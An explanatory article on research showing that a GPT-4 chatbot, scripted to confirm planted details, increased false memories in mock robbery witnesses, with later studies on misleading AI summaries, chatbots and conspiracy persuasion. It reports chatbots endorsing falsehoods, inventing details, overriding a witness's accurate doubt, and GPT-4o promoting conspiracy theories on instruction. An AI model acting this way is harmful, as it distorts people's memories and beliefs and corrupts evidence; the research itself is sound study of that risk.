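# Wazeer Zulfikar and the finding that chatbots can amplify false memories in witness interviews

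## Who Wazeer Zulfikar is and what counts as a false memory

Wazeer Zulfikar is a PhD researcher at the MIT Media Lab, where he builds wearable AI systems that help people remember. He is also the fourth of six authors on *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). In its experiment, people who had watched footage of a robbery formed more false memories of it when a chatbot questioned them than when they filled in a questionnaire. The chatbot ran on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language.

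Zulfikar belongs to the Media Lab's Fluid Interfaces group. According to his profile, MIT Media Lab's *Wazeer Zulfikar*, he has a degree from BITS Pilani in Goa, India, and has worked across machine learning and design at Google DeepMind and Samsung during his PhD. He holds five patents. He works on memory augmentation, the use of a device to record and return information that a person would otherwise have to remember. His projects include Memoro, a wearable assistant, and MemPal, a voice assistant for older people. He wants wearable AI to augment memory in a way that improves "agency while preserving autonomy". A second short biography, Menus of Change's *Wazeer Zulfikar*, gives a broader aim, to "extend human memory and cognition", and does not mention autonomy. Neither biography defines autonomy, but a device that could change what its wearer recalls without the wearer noticing would be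 hard to reconcile with preserving it. The false-memory experiment is therefore relevant to his own inventions as well as to police interviews.

Most of Zulfikar's public positions appear in co-authored papers, which give the authors' joint view. Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and Aditya Suri conceived and designed the 2024 experiment, and Zulfikar worked with them to build it, run it and analyse the results. The main text under his name alone is his master's thesis, *AI Interfaces for Augmenting Episodic Memory* (2024), which he wrote under the Media Lab professor Pattie Maes. Episodic memory is the memory of personal experiences. Zulfikar starts from the premise that poor sleep, ageing, dementia and fragmented attention make such memories hard to retrieve, and he sees AI as a new way to help, provided the interface fits in with how people behave. The thesis deals with difficulty recalling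 memories rather than with false ones.

### Smashed cars and a broken headlight

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that clearly differs from what did. Lying and forgetting do not count. Chan and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who held that people reconstruct an event when they remember it rather than replay a recording. If that is right, anything a person hears or reads after the event can end up in the reconstruction.

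Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and the last author on the 2024 experiment, began to test this in the early 1970s. For *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. For other viewers, the verb was "collided", "bumped", "contacted" or "hit". Viewers who were asked about cars that "smashed" gave the highest estimates.

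That result alone is weak evidence about memory, since a viewer who hesitates between two speeds may choose based on the verb. Stronger evidence came a week later, when the experimenters asked whether the viewers had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, yet the people who had heard "smashed" said yes more often (more than twice as often, according to LibreTexts' textbook chapter *The Misinformation Effect*), although this second question contained no loaded verb. Loftus and Palmer proposed that the film and the wording of the first question had merged into a single altered memory, as Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recall in *The history of an idea*.

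An even smaller change of wording can affect witnesses' answers. Loftus (1975) described an experiment she had published with Guido Zanni, in which 100 students watched a short film of a multiple-car accident and immediately filled in a 22-item questionnaire. Only six questions counted, three about things that had appeared in the film and three about things that had not. For half the students, these questions took the form "Did you see a broken headlight?"; for the other half, "the" replaced "a". According to a University of Saskatchewan textbook, students said yes more readily to "the broken headlight". "The" presupposes that there was a broken headlight, so the student only has to say whether they noticed it. Psychologists call this a misleading question because it takes a false detail for granted, as when an interviewer asks where the robbers' car stopped although the robbers came on foot.

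The misinformation effect, a term researchers were using by the late 1980s, is the change in what people report remembering about an event they witnessed after they encounter false information about it. In many hundreds of studies, researchers have shown people an event, given them false information about it, and then tested their memory of the original. Participants have remembered stop signs as yield signs and green jackets as brown. According to a review by Loftus and colleagues, delay strengthens the effect, because the original memory fades and people become worse at noticing that the new information contradicts it. Repetition also strengthens it. Karen Mitchell and Maria Zaragoza showed this in 1996 with a film of a burglary and a police chase, followed by questions that contained the false details either once or three times. An excellent memory does not seem to protect people from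 the effect. People with highly superior autobiographical memory, who recall their own past in unusual detail, accepted misinformation as often as ordinary participants did.

### What a wrong "yes" can mean

The misinformation effect is a change in what people *report*, and a report is only indirect evidence of memory. Suppose a witness has watched footage of robbers walking up to a store. An interviewer asks her one of the misleading questions from the 2024 experiment, whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". When someone later asks her whether the robbers had a car, she says yes.

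The witness may now remember a car in the footage, perhaps with a colour and a place at the kerb. That is a false memory in the strict sense. Or she may believe there was a car without remembering one, because the police asked about it and presumably know. She then has a false belief about the robbery, but her memory of the footage hasn't changed. She may also neither remember a car nor believe there was one, and say yes because that seems to be the wanted answer. This is compliance. When it happens in an experiment, psychologists call the change in answers a demand effect, meaning that participants say what they think is expected while their memory stays the same.

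An interviewer cannot distinguish compliance, belief and a changed memory with one yes-or-no question, but two further steps would help. First, a new interviewer with no tie to the old one could pay the witness for every correct answer. If she had only been complying, she now has a reason to stop and should no longer mention the car. If she remembers it or believes it was there, she will still mention it. Then the interviewer could ask how she knows. A witness who believes in the car but doesn't remember it can say "the other officer mentioned it" or "they must have got there somehow", while a witness whose memory has changed will say that she saw it. The order of the steps matters because telling her at the outset that some earlier questions contained mistakes would weaken both her belief and her compliance. The second step can also mislead, since a person who feels pressed to justify an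 answer may claim to have seen what she only assumes.

Guesses can also look like false memories. A witness who never noticed how the robbers arrived will sometimes say "car" by chance, so these experiments need a control group that receives no false information.

Counting false beliefs as false memories can more than double the reported rate of false memory. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported in 2015 that 70% of their participants formed a false memory of having committed a crime in adolescence, after interviews that mixed true childhood events with an invented one. Loftus and colleagues note that other researchers recoded the same data with different criteria and classed 26% of the cases as false memories and 43% as false beliefs. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies with 423 participants, in which 30.4% had formed a false memory of a whole invented event and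 another 23% accepted to some degree that it had happened.

Experiments with warnings also suggest that misinformation about small details doesn't always erase the original memory, since some people can give the right answer once they distrust the wrong one. In a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay, telling people afterwards that they had received misinformation cut its effect by nearly half, though results in individual studies ranged from no benefit to complete recovery.

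### The 2026 replication

In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), including Loftus, used three online studies to examine how much of the misinformation effect is compliance. They built on a 1978 experiment in which Loftus and her co-workers led witnesses to report the wrong traffic sign at the scene of an accident.

The first study replicated a 1978 experiment. Participants watched a car accident that the researchers created in the video game Grand Theft Auto. In a second session, they read statements from a supposed fellow witness that gave the correct traffic sign, a wrong one or none. They then chose between two signs. Participants who had read the misleading statement picked the correct sign less often than the controls. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the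 study as a successful replication and the only one on record there for that experiment.

In the second study, participants chose among four options and bet points on their answers according to how confident they were. Someone who remembered a stop sign but said "yield" to be agreeable would now lose points. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so Wiechert and colleagues conclude that demand effects explain only part of it. It is hard to tell how much they explain, because the study changed the number of options and the incentive at the same time. Betting also only discourages people from giving answers they don't believe. A participant who never noticed the sign and trusts the other witness will bet on the wrong answer in good faith. The remaining effect could therefore be changed memory, sincere belief or a mixture of the two.

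The third study examined what happens to the original memory. One account is that the false detail overwrites it, leaving a single trace. A second is that the original remains but the false detail blocks access to it. A third is that both details remain in memory and people report whichever is more active at the time. Wiechert and colleagues showed participants the misleading version before the original event. A false detail that arrives first has nothing to overwrite or block, but it could still be the more active of the two. The two-option test showed no misinformation effect, which favours overwriting or blocking, although the researchers warned that the change of order may itself have produced the result. Which of those two accounts is right matters for real witnesses, because better questioning might recover a blocked memory but not an overwritten one.

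### Wrong sources, approving interviewers and agreeable machines

A false detail can also seem like a memory without replacing a real one. People often remember information better than they remember where they got it. In a source monitoring error, a witness might correctly remember that a car came up but sincerely believe she saw it in the footage, when it came from the question. Loftus and colleagues explain that people make such errors when they try to fill gaps in memory and nothing indicates which source a detail came from.

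Confirmatory feedback is an interviewer's reply telling a witness that an answer was right. Zaragoza and colleagues showed in 2001, with human interviewers, that such feedback increases false memories of things witnesses had made up under questioning. *Increasing false recognition rates with confirmatory feedback* (2003) raises the question of whether the feedback changes the memory or only the belief. A participant told that an invented event was correct might come to picture it as part of the video, or might just grow surer that it had happened.

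Later work makes compliance, at least, an unlikely explanation. Rich et al. had interviewers force participants to fabricate answers about events they had never witnessed, then respond either neutrally or with approval, such as "that's right!" A week later, the participants gave an account in their own words, and those who had received approval included more of their fabrications. In a second experiment, the researchers first warned participants that the interview had been misleading, but the approved fabrications still appeared more often. Participants giving a free account had no questions to agree with, and those who had been warned were free to leave out what they had invented. They may still have believed their fabrications without remembering them, since people can recount what they merely take to be true.

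Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, is a further reason to expect approval from chatbots. Chan and colleagues call it a critical factor in how people become confident of false memories. In their account, the user offers a mistaken detail, the model endorses it, and the user takes the endorsement for corroboration. A careful human interviewer can learn not to say "that's right", but a sycophantic model tends to say it without being instructed to. In a witness interview, the witness could go along with the question and the model could then agree with the witness, each reinforcing the other. The 2024 experiment did not test whether a chatbot would agree with witnesses by itself, because the researchers had written the confirming replies into its instructions.

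## The witness-interview experiment and what "amplify" means in it

Chan and colleagues recruited 200 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website where people sign up for online studies, and put 50 in each of four groups. The chatbot that gave the confirming replies questioned only one of these groups. The researchers told everyone that the study was about what happens when people view video coverage of a crime, so that participants wouldn't guess it was about false memories.

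Each participant watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a supermarket in 2019, without being able to pause it. They then played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes, a filler task to put some time between the video and the next step. The control group answered no questions before the memory test. The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online form. A third group got the same questions from the pre-scripted chatbot, which waited for each answer and moved on without comment. The remaining 50 people got them from the generative chatbot, which used OpenAI's LLM GPT-4 to comment on the answers. The researchers introduced both chatbots to participants as an AI police chatbot.

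Five of the 25 questions were misleading, a method Loftus had used in 1975. They falsely implied that the robbers came by car, one of them pulled a knife on a customer, the cash went into a backpack, a robber wore a brown hoodie, and a robber had a tattoo. For instance, "Did the male customer resist when the robber brandished a knife?" directs attention to the customer and away from the knife.

The memory test had 25 questions of its own, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted any answer above the midpoint of 4 about one of the five planted details as a false memory, so a 5 counted as much as a 7. Each participant could have between zero and five false memories. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants took the same test again.

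Zulfikar helped to build, run and analyse the experiment but not to design it, so Chan, Pataranutaporn and Suri chose the comparison groups. Maes and Loftus supervised. Zulfikar's share of the implementation is hard to separate from Suri's. On his web page about the project, *AI and False Memories (Bachelor’s Thesis)*, Suri writes that he led the building of the system, including the chatbot interfaces.

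### Ninety-one false answers

The group that talked to the generative chatbot had the most false memories, both in the first session and a week later.

| Group | Mean false memories out of five, at once | Mean after a week | False answers at once, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 | 27 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 54 |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 67 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 91 |

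The last column multiplies each immediate mean by the 50 people in the group, who between them gave 250 answers about the planted details.

In their abstract, Chan and colleagues lead by comparing the generative chatbot group's 91 false answers with the control group's 27, "over 3 times" as many. That ratio is a poor measure of amplification. The control group never saw a misleading question, so its false answers are guesses and honest mistakes, and the gap of 64 includes the ordinary misinformation effect, which a plain form also produces. The control group also skipped the interview, so it took the test sooner after the video. The survey and the pre-scripted chatbot are better baselines because those participants met the same false details and got no feedback. Out of 250 answers, the generative chatbot group gave 37 more false ones than the survey group and 24 more than the pre-scripted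 chatbot group, which is less than one extra per person.

The other prominent figure in the abstract, 36.4%, is the share of answers that were false, 91 out of 250. The abstract describes it correctly, but elsewhere Chan and colleagues write that 36.4% of *users* were misled, and the same error appears on Suri's page. That can't be right, because 18 people, 36% of the group, could have given at most 90 false answers at five each. The mean of 1.82 false answers per person and the reported standard deviation of 1.24 imply that at least 36 of the 50 people had one or more false memories. Some of them would have made a mistake without any misleading question, as people in the control group did.

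The pre-scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey (P = 0.594). A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Putting the questions in a chat window and attributing them to an AI police officer therefore had no detectable effect, but adding GPT-4's comments increased false memories. The generative chatbot produced more of them than the survey (P = 0.0115) and the pre-scripted chatbot (P = 0.0395), as the researchers had predicted in a plan they registered in advance.

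The comparison between the two chatbots matters most for any claim about LLMs, but it is the more fragile result. Four groups make six pairs, and the more pairs researchers test, the more likely they are to find a difference by luck. In their methods, Chan and colleagues name the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests. The P values they report come from a milder procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of flukes among the significant results. With Bonferroni, the difference between the generative chatbot and the survey would still be barely significant, at about 0.046, but the difference between the two chatbots would not, at about 0.198. Correcting for all six pairs is arguably too strict when the researchers had planned two of them in advance, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it makes a replication more desirable.

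Journal reviewers would probably have asked about the mismatch. According to Suri's page, the team submitted the paper to *Science Advances* in August 2024, but no peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared. The MIT Media Lab project page still listed it as a preprint in November 2026, although two later false-memory studies on the page had been published in conference proceedings.

### The gap narrows within a week

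After a week, the generative chatbot group's mean had hardly changed, while the control group's had nearly doubled and the survey group's had risen by about a third. The generative chatbot group still exceeded the control group (P = 0.001), but it no longer differed significantly from the survey group (P = 0.148) or the pre-scripted chatbot group (P = 0.100). The ordinary misinformation effect, which is the difference between the survey and control groups, was no longer significant either (P = 0.093).

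These comparisons are in the supplementary material. In the main text, Chan and colleagues compare each group with its own earlier score, and they suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others. With about 50 people per group, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and the generative chatbot's group still had the highest mean. But the statistical evidence that this chatbot does more harm than a form comes entirely from a test that participants took within the same 30- to 45-minute session.

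Nobody had misled the control group, and Chan and colleagues propose source monitoring errors to explain its rise. The suggestions most likely came from the memory test itself. Someone who had read "Did you see one of the robbers having a tattoo?" in the first session might find the tattoo familiar a week later and say yes. If that happened, the test introduced some of the misinformation whose effects it was supposed to measure, which could have narrowed the gaps between the groups.

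A steady average also doesn't prove that the same false memories lasted. One participant may have lost the false memory about the car while another formed the one about the tattoo. The researchers have published their raw data, so anyone could check this by comparing each person's answers from one test to the next.

### What GPT-4's instructions required

The researchers' prompt told GPT-4 to assess each answer in no more than 60 words. It was to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence" when a participant gave the correct answer or, on the five misleading questions, the false one. For answers that contradicted these, the prompt supplied phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". It also told GPT-4 to confirm events in detail most of the time, with room for additional observations.

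Chan and colleagues print two of the exchanges. In one, a participant answered yes when asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car". The chatbot replied that this was correct, repeated the detail about the car as fact, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Strictly, the participant had agreed only that there was a camera. By the end of the reply they had read about the car three times, while survey participants had read about it once.

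In the other exchange, the question mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", though the robber had none, and the participant replied that they weren't sure there was one. GPT-4 responded that their answer did not "coincide with the records we have", that a tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. On the memory test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo. They may have come to remember one or deferred to what looked like police records.

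The tattoo exchange is not an example of sycophancy, because a sycophantic model would have agreed with the participant that there might have been no tattoo. Chan and colleagues write at one point that they prompted the generative chatbot to agree with participants' answers, but their prompt tied approval to the planted detail, whatever the participant thought. The chatbot therefore corrected participants who departed from that false detail.

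Unlike the pre-scripted chatbot, the generative chatbot used text from an LLM, gave confirmatory feedback, repeated the false details, contradicted accurate doubts and invented further details. The researchers changed all of these at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them raised the count from 67 to 91. Trust may also have played a part. The prompt called for approval of correct answers on the 20 ordinary questions, and a participant who got several accurate replies had some reason to believe the inaccurate ones.

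### Engagement or feedback

Chan and colleagues suggest that several causes worked together. They argue that a conversation is more engaging and personal than a form, so people pay more attention and encode the false details more strongly. As evidence, they cite a significant increase in false memories with both chatbots compared with the survey, but their statistics show no significant increase for the pre-scripted chatbot. If engagement with a chat window were enough, that group should have formed clearly more false memories than the survey group.

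Their other suggestions fit the results better. One is that immediate feedback gives people a sense of confirmation, and another is that repeating a false detail in a slightly different context makes it harder for them to remember where they first encountered it. Chan and colleagues add that people may see an AI system as an authority, but participants believed that both chatbots were police AIs, so authority alone can't explain why the chatbots' effects differed.

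Loftus gave a simpler account in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*: "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." If the feedback is positive, she said, people become more likely to accept the answer, whether it is true or false. Her account doesn't depend on the interviewer being a machine. In Zaragoza and colleagues' 2001 experiments, *Interviewing Witnesses*, the interviewers were human, and merely calling an answer correct instead of saying "O.K." had an effect a week later.

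A pre-scripted chatbot with the same feedback would show whether the LLM contributed anything. It would have been easy to build, since five misleading questions, each answered yes or no, need only ten stock replies. If it also produced about 91 false answers, that would suggest the feedback caused them and GPT-4 wasn't needed. If it produced fewer, the likely reason would be that an LLM adapts its wording to each person.

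The experiment had no human interviewer who gave the same replies as the chatbot, so it can't show whether a chatbot distorts memory more than a person does. Such a comparison is feasible. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, researchers had an LLM and untrained people interview children about a staged event. The witness-interview experiment also lacked a neutral LLM that acknowledged answers without judging them. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* gives some reason to expect that a neutral chatbot would do little harm. In that study, mock witnesses first gave an account to a carefully managed chatbot, to a person, or to nobody. A week later, those who had given an account to the chatbot or the person recalled the event in more detail and more accurately than those who had given none.

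The word "amplifies" in the 2024 paper's title is accurate in a narrow sense. A chatbot whose makers instructed it to endorse falsehoods produced more false memories, at least in the short term, than the same misleading questions did without feedback.

### Confidence and susceptibility

Chan and colleagues also report that the generative chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, from 0.475 in the control group to 1.02, on a scale from 0 to 3. They calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory. Only answers above 4 counted, so every false memory scores 1, 2 or 3, and the average should be at least 1. But the average was below 1 in three of the four groups, so zeros must have entered the calculation, probably from participants who had no false memories.

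If so, the measure partly reflects how common false memories were, which the researchers had already counted. Suppose everyone with a false memory scores 2 for confidence and everyone else scores 0. A group will average 1 if half its members have a false memory and 0.5 if a quarter do, even though those with false memories are equally confident in both cases. This is an inference from the published averages, and someone could check it by leaving the zeros out of the public data. Even on the published measure, the generative chatbot did not significantly raise confidence above the survey or the pre-scripted chatbot in the first session. A week later, confidence was significantly higher with the generative chatbot than with the pre-scripted one (P = 0.034), but the difference from the survey narrowly missed significance (P = 0.054).

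The evidence on who is most susceptible is weaker still. Before the experiment, Chan and colleagues registered the hypothesis that factors such as age, gender and education would change the size of the chatbots' effect. None of those three was significantly associated with the number of false memories. They still conclude that the results support the hypothesis, because other traits were significantly associated with it. People had more false memories if they were more familiar with AI, less familiar with chatbots, or more interested in crime investigations.

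The researchers suggest that the results for AI familiarity and chatbot familiarity differ because general knowledge of AI doesn't teach people how chatbots go wrong. That may be true, but people familiar with one are usually familiar with the other, and a regression can give two overlapping measures opposite signs for purely statistical reasons. The model also had 17 coefficients, so about one could look significant by chance, although the result for chatbot familiarity (P = 0.0003) is too strong to dismiss that way.

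A trait moderates the chatbots' effect only if the size of that effect depends on the trait. Testing this requires interactions between each trait and the type of interview, but the researchers' published table has none and only relates traits to false memories in general. People who follow crime stories, for example, may have been more likely to answer yes when asked about a knife or a backpack full of cash, whether a chatbot, a form or nobody had mentioned it before.

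## Later experiments on AI, memory and belief, and the response to the finding

In the 2024 experiment, the chatbot endorsed false details because Chan and colleagues had instructed it to. Most people who talk to a chatbot about something they saw will use one without such instructions, though it may still make mistakes. Later experiments suggest that one plausible mistake in an AI summary can change what many people report having seen. It is less clear whether an ordinary conversation can do the same, because the closest test was small and had no comparison group without AI.

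### Chatbots that mislead on purpose

Four of Zulfikar's co-authors on the 2024 experiment published two follow-ups in 2025 with another researcher, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok. Zulfikar did not co-author either.

In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave 180 people an article and divided them into five groups. One group did nothing further, one read an honest summary of the article, one read a misleading summary, and the other two discussed the article with a chatbot that either stayed honest or slipped in false details. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. Hedrih reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (2026) that people misinformed by the chatbot also remembered less of the correct information.

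Including an honest chatbot lets researchers separate the effect of the false details from the effect of talking to an LLM, which the 2024 experiment could not do. The misleading summary also contained false information, so the misleading chatbot's larger effect is evidence that conversation adds something. It is less clear what it adds, but a conversation may take longer than reading a summary, repeat a false detail, or get people to put it into their own words. The participants were also remembering an article rather than an event, and someone who misremembers an article may simply have come to believe something different about its subject.

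In the other follow-up, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs again or versions that AI had edited, turned into video, or both. AI-made videos of edited photographs led to the most false memories, 2.05 times as many as the unedited photographs.

### Writing a witness statement with GPT-4

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, studied a more everyday use of AI. They showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a suspected robbery in a convenience store. A person in a helmet enters, people collapse, a yellow liquid spills and a bottle rolls across the floor, but no weapon is clearly visible. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote witness statements with GPT-4, using it however they liked.

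Thirteen of them used GPT-4 with no special instructions. The other 15 used a guided version, whose prompt followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. If a participant mentioned a vehicle, the guided chatbot was to ask what colour it was, not whether it was red. Neither version had instructions to mislead anyone. After another hour, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

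The two groups' accuracy was almost identical, at 24.23 correct answers with ordinary GPT-4 and 24.20 with the guided version. Because nobody wrote a statement without GPT-4, both versions could have helped or harmed memory to the same degree. The test may also have been too hard to reveal a difference. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would give an average of 25 correct answers, although "unsure" answers presumably lowered the real scores.

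The groups did differ in how favourably they judged the intruder in the video. Zhou and colleagues added up three ratings into a score from 3 to 21, with higher scores for a more favourable view. The average was 8.15 with ordinary GPT-4 and 10.00 with the guided version (P = 0.043). This was the only significant difference among four kinds of judgement, and a Bonferroni correction for four tests would raise the P value to about 0.17, so the result justifies little more than a larger study.

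Confidence showed a similar pattern. With the guided version, people who felt they understood the incident clearly also tended to get more facts right. Zhou and colleagues found no such link with ordinary GPT-4, but those who felt clear about the incident tended to trust its output more and judge the intruder more harshly. If that held up, it would matter in court, where a witness's confidence is one of the few things a jury can observe. But the groups had only 13 and 15 people, so a correlation could be significant in one and not the other by chance.

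The interviews afterwards reveal more about how an ordinary error gets into a statement. Participants noticed when GPT-4 added sounds, because the video was silent, and when it mentioned a fire. They were much less sure when it got the number of people or the colour of someone's clothes wrong, and tended to blame their own memory. One participant suspected that GPT-4 had added details but let them stand "because I wasn't too sure, I just didn't know how to correct it". Another had used the guided version, which gave no confirmatory feedback, but still assumed that what they had said was right because GPT-4 "didn't say I was wrong".

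People can also lose track of where ideas came from when the AI has said nothing false. IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), a Chinese account of a Washington Post article, describes an experiment in which people came up with some ideas with AI and others without it. A week later, they had trouble telling which ideas were their own, which is a source monitoring error.

### Mistakes in AI summaries

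In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno studied errors in AI summaries, which people can encounter without talking to a chatbot. Sim and Kohno work at Georgetown University and Eiger at the University of Washington. They first measured how often AI summaries contain errors, then tested how an incorrect summary affects memory.

For the audit, the researchers used two 25-second animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral, avoid speculation and write at least 300 words. Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes. Sixty-five per cent contained inaccuracies that the researchers classed as critical, and 60% added things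 that weren't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles. Nineteen of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

These figures are a poor guide to AI summaries in general. There were only two clips, both animated, and Flash-Lite is a lightweight model from an older generation. The prompt also encouraged padding by asking for 300 words on 25 seconds of video. But these limitations don't excuse leaving out the collision, the only important event.

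In the memory experiment, 331 people completed both sessions, and 328 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. Each participant watched one of the clips, which differed mainly in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 questions with two options each. Of those who had read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one.

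Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes this as a fall in accuracy "from 84% down to 45%", but the two figures come from different groups, not from the same people before and after. The group that scored 84% had just read an accurate summary that reminded them of the answer, so their score doesn't measure unaided memory. People who read no summary, or one that didn't mention the sign, would probably have scored in between. The gap of 39 percentage points therefore combines the harm from a wrong summary with the help from a right one. Wiechert and colleagues avoided this problem in their replication by including a control group whose statement left the sign out.

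SmarterArticles points out that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss and concludes that people had come to remember the false sign instead of the real one. Some probably had, but if about half the participants read the misleading summary, a score that close to 50% could be due to chance, so the result is also consistent with many people losing confidence in their memory and guessing. Others may have trusted the summary without remembering the sign it named.

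The researchers also introduced the wrong sign themselves. They edited AI-generated summaries, removing sentences about the details that differed between the clips and inserting AI-generated text from other summaries. SmarterArticles argues that this matters less than it might seem, since the audit had found such errors to be routine. That's fair for inaccuracies, which were common, but not for the audit's most striking failure, leaving out a collision. The experiment did not test whether such an omission makes people forget the collision. The interviews by Zhou and colleagues suggest that readers may catch an error that large but miss a wrong colour or sign.

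Sim, Eiger and Kohno told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. The stated author made no difference to how often participants accepted the false detail. A summary can therefore distort what people report without anyone intending it, and without a chatbot, an approving reply or a claim to police authority. AI's role was to supply the error, and the results gave no sign that people accept a false detail more readily from AI than from a person.

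### Safeguards for police and witnesses

Police officers in several US states already file reports that software drafts from body-camera audio, according to SmarterArticles. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", an officer who was there and checks the draft. Sim, Eiger and Kohno argue that the draft may change the memory the officer needs to check it. Their audit covered summaries of video, so it can't show how often the audio tools make mistakes, but the argument applies to any draft with mistakes in it.

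Chan and colleagues had called for warnings about the risk of false memories from AI. A label alone seems too weak a warning, since it made no difference whether people thought AI or a person had written the traffic summary. Being less trusting of AI or more familiar with it did not help either.

Stronger measures worked better in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired people's memory and changed their view of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers found two safeguards, actively monitoring for errors and watching body-camera footage, "largely effective"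 at reducing these effects.

The difference between a label and active monitoring makes sense, because a label gives readers a general reason for doubt, whereas someone looking for errors has to compare each detail with what they remember. The older research on warnings also suggests that people can often recover the right answer if they have a reason to try. Footage helps by showing people the facts again, which is useful to an officer with a camera but not to a bystander whose memory is the only record.

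This may not carry over well to police work, for two reasons. The participants had read about the incident, not witnessed it, and they had to check only one report, whereas an officer who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 drafts may not look very hard at the next one. As an extra precaution, officers could write down what they remember before they open the draft, which would at least preserve an account that the AI had not influenced. Witnesses who want a chatbot's help with a statement could do the same.

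Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI's influence on memory could have therapeutic uses, and *Synthetic Human Memories* proposes "therapeutic memory reframing". These proposals are hard to reconcile with the call for warnings, because checking a new version of a memory against the old one protects a witness but would probably make the therapy less effective. Some patients are also witnesses, and softening a distressing memory of an assault could damage the evidence against the attacker. The experiments support the concern about accuracy, but none of them tested a therapy, so the therapeutic benefit is still speculative.

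### Changing beliefs without changing memories

A chatbot can persuade someone that the government controls people with chemtrails without giving them a false memory. Experiments on persuasion are therefore weak evidence about false memories, but they show whether an LLM is more persuasive when its claims are true.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth from 0 to 100. An LLM then argued for or against it. In the first three of their four experiments, which used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, average belief changed by the following number of points.

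| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, arguments against a conspiracy theory were not significantly more persuasive on average than arguments for it, though they did produce more large shifts in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. The ordinary model followed the researchers' instructions, as GPT-4 had in the witness interviews, and tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the relevant conversations.

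A one-line instruction telling GPT-4o to use accurate arguments also cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its power to debunk them about the same. Belief in the theories still rose a little when the model promoted them. Some of its claims were still false (5.9%, down from 22.8%), and a model can also mislead by choosing only the true facts that suit its case. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

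The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After a second conversation in which people learned that the model had misled them and saw its claims rebutted, their belief dropped below its starting level, by 5.8 points in the first experiment. A witness's altered memory may be harder to correct, because participants could weigh new evidence about chemtrails, but a witness to a robbery has no new evidence unless there is footage.

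AI can also correct false beliefs that people already hold, although the benefit may not last once they stop using it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026, first posted in 2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues had 67 people judge over a month whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. Their chatbot behaved much like the one in the 2024 witness interviews, except that it reinforced correct judgements and argued against wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 21% on average while people had its help.

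By the fourth week, though, their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people came to depend on the AI. Since all the participants used the chatbot, some of the decline could be boredom with the task. The gain with AI may also be larger than people would get in practice, because the researchers had removed six of their original 55 news items after the system misjudged them, leaving only items it had classified correctly.

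### How the press and other researchers used the finding

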